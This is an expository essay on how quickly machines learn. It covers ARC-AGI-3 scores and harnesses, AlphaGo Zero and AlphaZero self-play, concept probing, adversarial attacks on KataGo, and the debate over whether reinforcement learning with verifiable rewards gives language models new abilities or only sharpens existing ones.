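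Chollet also designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player has at most seven kinds of action and no instructions, so it must discover what the actions do, what counts as winning and how to win. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol and must change it to match a target before running out of energy. Every game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

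The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine completes it in *a* actions, its score for that level is

*S* = (min(1.15, *h*/*a*))<sup>2</sup>.

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A failed level counts as zero. Later levels carry more weight, so the sixth counts six times as much as the first. The score for a game is the weighted average of its levels, with a maximum of 100%, and the final score is the average over all games. Reasoning between moves does not affect the score, however long it takes, so the benchmark measures sample efficiency.

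The foundation states that people can solve all the games, but a game qualified even if only two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level, which leaves out those who got stuck. A typical member of the public would therefore score below 100%.

At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on a set of 55 unpublished games. If each game had six levels, a player that matched the human baseline on the first level of every game and failed the rest would score nearly 5%, so the models had learned almost nothing. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, and that the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections.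 In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two of them. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compresses the record of a long game instead of losing it. OpenAI designed these memory features for its own models. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

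| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory made a bigger difference than longer reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features roughly tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Much of the earlier failure thus came from models losing track of what they had worked out.

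TNW objects that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The objection is sound, because models should be compared under the same conditions, and the Standard harness provides them. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment before.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even when the machines won.

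People still learned more cheaply. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while human participants received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished.

Astra also invented a compact shorthand for its notes, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. This shorthand resembles the explicit concepts that Asvin G. describes, though the notes do not show whether Astra could have solved the games without it. The concepts in these games are new only to the player, since a human designer thought of every rule first. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

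A harness can supply a method of learning as well as a memory. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a computer program that predicts the result of each action. The harness runs all the earlier moves through the program and reports every wrong prediction. When the program correctly predicts the results of all those moves, the model uses it to search for a plan without taking any actions in the game. The harness then carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as a result differs from the prediction, so that the model can revise its theory.

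The method raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 25 public games from 58.7%, in an ordinary programming harness, to 99.2%. The model used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against earlier moves | 62.3% |
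| No tools for searching ahead | 59.2% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop at the first surprise | 52.4% |

On one level, the model with a prose theory kept revisiting the same rules and took 1,219 actions, while the model with a program took 279. Having a precise, testable theory saved many trials. Stopping at the first wrong prediction helped even more, as one would expect given how many actions dead ends waste. In one game without that safeguard, the model predicted that it could refuel twice at the same station, continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

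These results come from the public games, which the ARC Prize Foundation considers a poor measure of progress because they are easier and researchers can adapt a harness to them. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. There is some evidence that Schema is more general. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games and lost 34 lives with Schema, compared with 11 wins and 96 lives lost without it.

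### What people bring to the first trial

Critics object that comparing trial counts favors people, who start with evolved brains and years of experience. Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured this advantage in 2018 by removing familiar visual clues from a simple video game while keeping its rules the same. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 when some kinds of clue were removed.

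Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge into account, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to control for it. The games rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that they can bounce and that some of them pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go". But the designers could not rule out all other prior knowledge, because someone who has played other video games will expect a goal, a series of levels and perhaps a limited supply of energy.

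Language models also start with prior knowledge. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, including a great deal of computer code, and a developer can add puzzles similar to those in a test. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number code for the colours in earlier ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included a lot of ARC data. Because a model may have trained on similar games before it plays a new one, trial counts can overstate how fast machines learn, too.

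Adding evolution's trials to the human total would not settle the matter, because nobody knows how many of an organism's struggles equal one move in a video game. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which could store at most about 750 megabytes. That leaves little room for detailed knowledge of the world, but natural selection took billions of years to produce it. The plain count is fair for predicting who will master the next game in fewer moves, because prior knowledge is part of what makes a player good. A fair comparison of learning methods would require both learners to start with the same knowledge, which researchers can arrange for two programs but not for a program and a person.

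## What self-play taught machines in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with no knowledge of Go except the rules. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of games between people, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). Board games are the clearest case of fast search producing concepts, partly because researchers can stop training at any point and look at what the program has learned.

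### How the loop works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. David Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). A single neural network takes in the position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of who will win. It starts with random connection strengths, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats these steps:

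1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. The search follows moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, and the network judges the positions it reaches. The result is a new set of probabilities, highest for the moves that the search explored most.
2. The program chooses a move using the new probabilities, then does the same for the other side. When the game ends, the rules decide the winner.
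3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those of the search, and its forecasts come closer to the actual results.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. A search of 800 lines finds that A loses several stones to a strong reply, so it spends 500 of the 800 lines on B. Training then pushes the network's probability for B towards 500/800, or 62.5%. In similar positions the network will now propose B immediately, so the search can look further ahead.

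Training minimises the quantity

(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖<sup>2</sup>.

Here *v* is the forecast and *z* is the result of the game, so the first term is larger when the forecast is worse. The second term is a sum over all moves, where *p* is the network's probability for a move and *π* is the search's. It is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The last term keeps the connection strengths *θ* from growing too large.

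The search can improve on the network because it looks ahead. The results of finished games matter just as much, since without them the network and the search could converge on the same wrong answers.

### Three days and 4.9 million games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, though that version had trained for months. A 40-day run produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

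AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. That is about 27 times the 182,500 games a professional would play at ten a day for fifty years. Few professionals can have played even that many, and they reach full strength long before the fifty years are over. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned in far less time than people do but needed far more games.

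Training AlphaGo Zero took a great deal of computation. In its match against an earlier version, it ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version used 48. But in training it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 games a second. At roughly 200 moves a game, that is about 3,800 moves a second, with a search before each, which requires far more than one machine.

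A reader commenting on a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* called the comparison with human progress far-fetched. The reader thought a bright person who could play ten games a day for 10,000 years without ageing would end up stronger than the program, AlphaGo Zero. That may be true, but nobody lives that long, so it only counts against the claim that the program learns more from each game. The reader also pointed out that human players have to teach a beginner from nothing every forty years, which the program never has to do. But those beginners start with books, proverbs and teachers, while AlphaGo Zero had to find everything itself.

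After three hours of self-play, the program captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. At ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory, influence and which groups can survive. It also rediscovered many *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that people play. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a joseki common among professionals, but it later dropped this for a variation of its own.

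AlphaGo Zero did not learn everything in the order that people do. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board in a repeating pattern of moves. Human novices quickly learn to look along the diagonal to see how the chase will end. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that AlphaGo Zero took longer than expected to learn this. The article's explanation, that the program cannot extrapolate, is too strong, because the program plays well in positions it has never seen, and almost every game soon reaches one. But a tree search has to go through a ladder move by move, while a person can follow the whole ladder with one short rule.

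### When chess concepts appear

AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the program's chess network at many stages of training to see whether it had developed the concepts that human players use, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety.

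The researchers defined a concept as any function that gives a number for each position. Many came from Stockfish, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as mobility and threats. For each concept, the researchers fitted a *probe*, a simple weighted sum of the network's activations, on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on new positions. If the probe predicts the concept well, and much better than a probe that sees only the board, the network has probably computed something close to that concept.

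Training lasted a million steps. Each step used 4,096 positions, with an average of at most 30 from each game, which gives a rough minimum for the number of games played.

| Training steps | Games, at least | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 2.2 million | Material (the value of the pieces on the board) begins to influence the network's forecasts |
| 25,000–60,000 | 3.4–8.2 million | Standard openings |
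| 32,000 | 4.4 million | King safety, threats and mobility begin to influence the forecasts |
| 128,000 | 17 million | The relative values of the pieces are close to those in chess books |

Chess beginners learn from a teacher in their first lesson that a rook is worth more than a knight. AlphaZero needed about two million games before material had much influence on its forecasts. It then progressed quickly, adopting the most popular first move, advancing the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training.

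The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared different stages of training without seeing these results. He judged from 100 games between each pair of versions that the program had a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one by 32,000. By 64,000 steps it had improved mainly in king safety, and by 128,000 it was much better at telling which attacks would succeed.

Kramnik also noticed that tactical skill, such as winning a piece in a few moves, seemed to come before slower, positional skill. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the search gets deeper as the network improves. An untrained network spreads its probability evenly over the 20 possible first moves. After a million training steps, its preferences were as concentrated as an even choice among seven or eight moves. If the same numbers held at every move, 800 lines could cover about two moves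 with 20 options each, but more than three with seven. Match results gave the idea only slight support, since the version at 64,000 steps was stronger than the one at 32,000 by 365 Elo points in tactical openings and by 343 in positional ones.

AlphaZero's choice of first move in chess narrowed during training, while the human choice widened over five centuries. Nearly all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn, though the database has only 135 of them. By the end of the twentieth century, first moves in top-level play were as varied as if players chose evenly among nearly four moves.

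Some of what the program learned depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies, which are about equally good according to chess theory. Of four training runs, two ended with a strong preference for one reply and two for the other. Players long thought one of the replies, the Berlin defence, was slightly inferior, until Kramnik made it fashionable. In the runs that ended with a preference for the Berlin, that preference appeared soon after the network had mastered the basics. But the concepts themselves developed very similarly when McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second run.

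A successful probe shows a correlation, so the network may be using something that merely tends to accompany the human concept. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, hardly showed up. The method finds only concepts people already have, since the researchers must write a formula for each one in advance.

### From AlphaZero to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not have. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because these positions probably required something the program had learned only near the end of training.

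In each position, AlphaZero's search picks one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that it did so because of some concept, which should be more strongly present along the chosen line (or less, if the plan was to avoid something). They represented the concept as a direction *v* in the network's activation space and looked for the simplest *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step *t*,

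where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. "Simplest" means the smallest total of absolute values, which makes most of the entries in *v* zero.

This produced many candidates, and the researchers removed most of them with two tests. The first checked whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right moves in positions that illustrated the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For those that survived, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the earlier version to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 passes of self-play.

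In a second test, for novelty, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because both sets of positions pass through the same network, the test avoids Churchland's problem of matching two different activation spaces. But it shows only that a pattern is rarer in human games, and a player may know an idea but rarely get to use it.

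Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions and tried to solve new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying than before. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and admired such plans.

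Four players are too few for a reliable estimate of how much people can learn this way. They may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, apart from any particular concept. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the players later won more games. Still, they learned concepts from a handful of examples that AlphaZero had needed millions of games to find. They learned them without names or definitions, so the concepts were still implicit.

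Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances compared with the program's own choices. This required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every human move.

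The quality of professional play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves not found in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore. The timing is consistent with this, but it is hard to tell from the data whether a player has understood a new idea or memorised a program's move, because a memorised move also counts as new the first time a professional plays it.

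### Rings of stones

A program can be far stronger than any person and still lack a concept that an amateur has. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that learned mainly through self-play (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and the capture usually decides the game.

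The attack worked even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. One member of the team, a strong amateur, learned to carry it out without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

More search does little to help, because the search can look far ahead only if the network narrows the options at each move. This narrowing makes the search fast, but a network that wrongly rates the ring as safe is likely to leave out the attacker's quiet surrounding moves, so the search can miss the mistake. The network also misjudges the positions at the end of each line.

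Self-play then has little chance to correct the error. Two copies of a program that considers such rings safe will seldom try to capture one, so few games end in the loss that would change the network's forecasts. Training is stuck at something like a local maximum, where more games of the usual kind bring no improvement. AlphaZero's training added some randomness to its games, but random moves are unlikely to produce the long sequence needed to capture a ring.

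KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added examples from this attacker too. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The win rates were lower than against the original KataGo, so the extra training had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness.

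The new rings had different arrangements of stones, but the paper describes them all as easy for a person to handle. Someone who knows that a group dies when it runs out of adjacent empty points can count those points whatever the group's shape. KataGo seems to have learned something that agrees with this rule in nearly all the positions it meets but fails on shapes it has rarely seen. Each round of extra training fixed its play on some shapes but not others. The gap hardly matters in ordinary games, where KataGo still beats the best professionals, unless an opponent looks for it.

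### What games provide

AlphaGo Zero's success depended on three features of Go. The rules are exact, so the program could know the result of every move it considered. Each trial required only computation, so waiting for experiments did not limit the speedup in the way Amdahl's law describes. The rules also determined the winner of each finished game with certainty, whatever the program had predicted. Self-play helped too, because the opponent was always about as strong as the learner and the games were never hopeless or too easy.

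Few other fields have all of these.

| Field | Exact rules | Cheap trials | Certain verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a complete proof |
| Programming | Yes | Usually | Only as good as the tests |
| New materials | Known, but too costly to compute exactly | Only in rough simulation | After a laboratory test |
| Medicine | No | No | After long trials, with some doubt |

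Formal mathematics comes closest to Go and chess, and researchers have adapted self-play methods to theorem proving. But an unfinished proof has no score, and the rules of logic don't determine which theorems are worth proving. A programmer can run a program millions of times, but a program that passes every test may still fail in a case nobody tested, as KataGo does.

Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of proteins with great accuracy. However, it learned mainly from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, because no simulator could produce correct examples the way a Go program produces games.

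## Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning in language models

A language model can search for a solution by attempting a problem many times. It picks each word partly at random, so its attempts differ, and one correct attempt among thousands is enough if there is a way to identify it. Developers also train models on the successful attempts, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on the results of its own search. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only lets it solve the same problems in fewer attempts.

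### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt. All of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@100 | pass@10,000 | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | almost 100% | 7 |
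| 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 6,931 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | about 693,000 |

A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average over its problems. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing *N* answers to each problem, where *N* is at least *k*, and counting the correct ones. If two of ten answers to a problem are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three answers include no correct one, so the estimated pass@3 for that problem is 64/120, or about 53%.

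Repeated sampling is a crude search because the model starts every attempt afresh, whereas a modern satisfiability solver records why earlier attempts failed. The attempts also share the same blind spots, since they all come from the same model. If a problem falls in one of them, the chance *p* that any one attempt succeeds is close to zero, however many times the model tries.

### Coverage and the need for a verifier

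In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, a set of competition problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
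| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite, real faults in software | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of problems in a single attempt. A model as small as Pythia-160M probably guessed many of its correct answers on MATH, since a problem counted as solved if the final answer was right, and many of the answers are small whole numbers.

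Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. A single problem behaves differently. At a success rate of 1%, it goes from unlikely to almost certain between ten attempts and a thousand. But problems vary enormously in difficulty, and each tenfold increase brings in those with success rates about ten times lower. Brown and colleagues fitted many of their curves with the formula

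coverage ≈ exp(*ak*<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *a* and *b* are negative constants. A curve of this form through the SWE-bench results for one and 250 attempts predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% they measured. It would put 2,500 attempts at about 70%.

These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. Unit tests can often do this for a program, and a proof checker can do it for a formal proof. For ordinary maths questions, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and having another model score the answers. The first method will never select a correct answer that turns up only once in 10,000 attempts. As the number of attempts per problem on MATH rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the better of the two methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

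When correct answers are rare, the verifier must also be very accurate. If one answer in a million is correct and the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, it will accept about 1,000 bad answers for every correct one.

### Rewarding successful attempts

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses the verifier during training. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. In a common method called GRPO, the weight of answer *i* is

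*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model then learns nothing from the reward on that problem. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups. The model therefore learns least from problems just beyond its ability.

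### The base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

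Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves one 80% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 40%, while its pass@256 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

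They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, which other researchers call *sharpening*. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also used perplexity to measure how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. It was low, which means the base model already assigned these answers a relatively high probability.

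The perplexity test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that the base model would ever write a given answer, because a 1,000-word text with a perplexity of 1.1 has a probability of about 10<sup>−41</sup>. The model's chance of solving a problem is the combined probability of all the correct answers, which only repeated sampling measures.

Guessing is a more serious problem for the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get 23% of them within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They could clearly judge the base model's reasoning on six hard AIME problems it had answered correctly, and five of these had at least one sound solution. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where a guess would hardly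 ever pass all the tests.

But a model could gain new abilities from a teacher. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. They limited their conclusion to the RLVR methods of the time and left open whether much longer training would change the result.

### Longer training and harder problems

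Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they objected that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before the models had begun to explore. NVIDIA's related report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles, science and programming. Training penalised the model for straying from a reference copy of itself, and the team periodically updated that copy so that the model could keep changing. The model's success rate on the first attempt (pass@1) rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles, but these gains don't show whether the base model could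 have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.

Long training alone is probably not enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 7,500 problems for 20 rounds. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied.

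Their remedy gives the most weight to problems on which all eight attempts failed. It makes the wrong answers from those attempts less probable, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| After GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
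| After the new method | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method keeps most of the gain on the first attempt without doing worse at 256 attempts. Its ten-point lead over the base model on AIME is weaker evidence of new ability, since the exam has only 30 problems and the lead is three problems. More varied guessing may also explain part of the lead, because the method discourages repeated wrong answers and the scoring accepted a response if any of the answers it marked as final was right.

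Cai and colleagues instead combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The effect is large for so few examples, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher, as in Yue and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-R1.

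Mazes provide better evidence that a model can learn to solve problems it could not solve before. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that reads images could not solve mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns, even in 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, and the length it could manage rose from two steps to about six. If a model fails 512 times in a row, its true success rate is very probably below 0.6%, so the improvement was large. The trained model still struggled with mazes much harder than those it had trained on.

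Other reports of new abilities are based on fewer attempts or fewer problems. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search through documents, and its best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. But Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained models. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model with a different objective. It solved every problem that its base model and a GRPO-trained version could solve, plus three more. The base model gave the solutions to those three a low probability, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had seen.

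The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when models had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened them. When it was applied directly to a partly trained model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

The most detailed case for sharpening is *What Outcome RL Buys*. Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. Because a model may fail by reaching the length limit before it answers, Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often once finished, and reach, meaning success on problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang also subtracted the problems that only the base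 model solved, because either model can miss a problem by chance.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better with 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their base models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved and found that only five showed real differences. The 20 models included a later version of the ProRL model. By Yang's main measure, its whole gain on physics under an 8,000-token limit came from finishing in time.

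This is strong evidence about physics and maths, but Yang did not test the logic puzzles on which the NVIDIA report found its largest gain. All 20 models started from versions that had already learned to reason at length, partly from stronger models, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the leading commercial models, because their developers do not release the versions from before reinforcement learning.

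### When reliability becomes a new ability

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. This is trivially true in one sense, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof if given unlimited attempts. So a "new" ability has to mean one the base model could not show within a realistic number of attempts.

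On that definition, making a model more reliable at single steps can give it new abilities on long problems. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 60% of the time, and training on short problems raises this to 95%. On a 30-step problem, its success rate rises from 0.6<sup>30</sup>, about one in 4.5 million, to 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. The base model would need about three million attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, and the trained model would need three. The base model could already produce every step, but nobody would have found the whole solution by sampling from it. The improvement on mazes may be an example.

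By Asvin G.'s definitions, such a model has learned an implicit concept, a better sense of which step to take. An explicit concept would require a step that the base model never wrote. Yang looked for such steps in 40 physics problems that the base model solved only occasionally. In 28 of them, the right and wrong solutions differed in more than answer format or grading. The check judged 26 steps decisive, and all 26 also appeared in the base model's other attempts. The check relied on a language model to read the solutions and covered only problems the base model could sometimes solve, so it is weak evidence about problems the base model never solves.

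A convincing test of new ability would use problems that nobody can solve by guessing, such as formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. The base model would get hundreds or thousands of attempts, with enough space to finish each one, and training would exclude any teacher's solutions. Researchers would then retest the base and trained models with fresh attempts and count the problems that the model could no longer solve after training as well as those it newly solved. If the trained model still succeeded regularly where the base model always failed, they could check whether the decisive step appeared anywhere in the base model's failed attempts. Its presence would suggest that training had made the model more reliable, while its absence would suggest a new idea.

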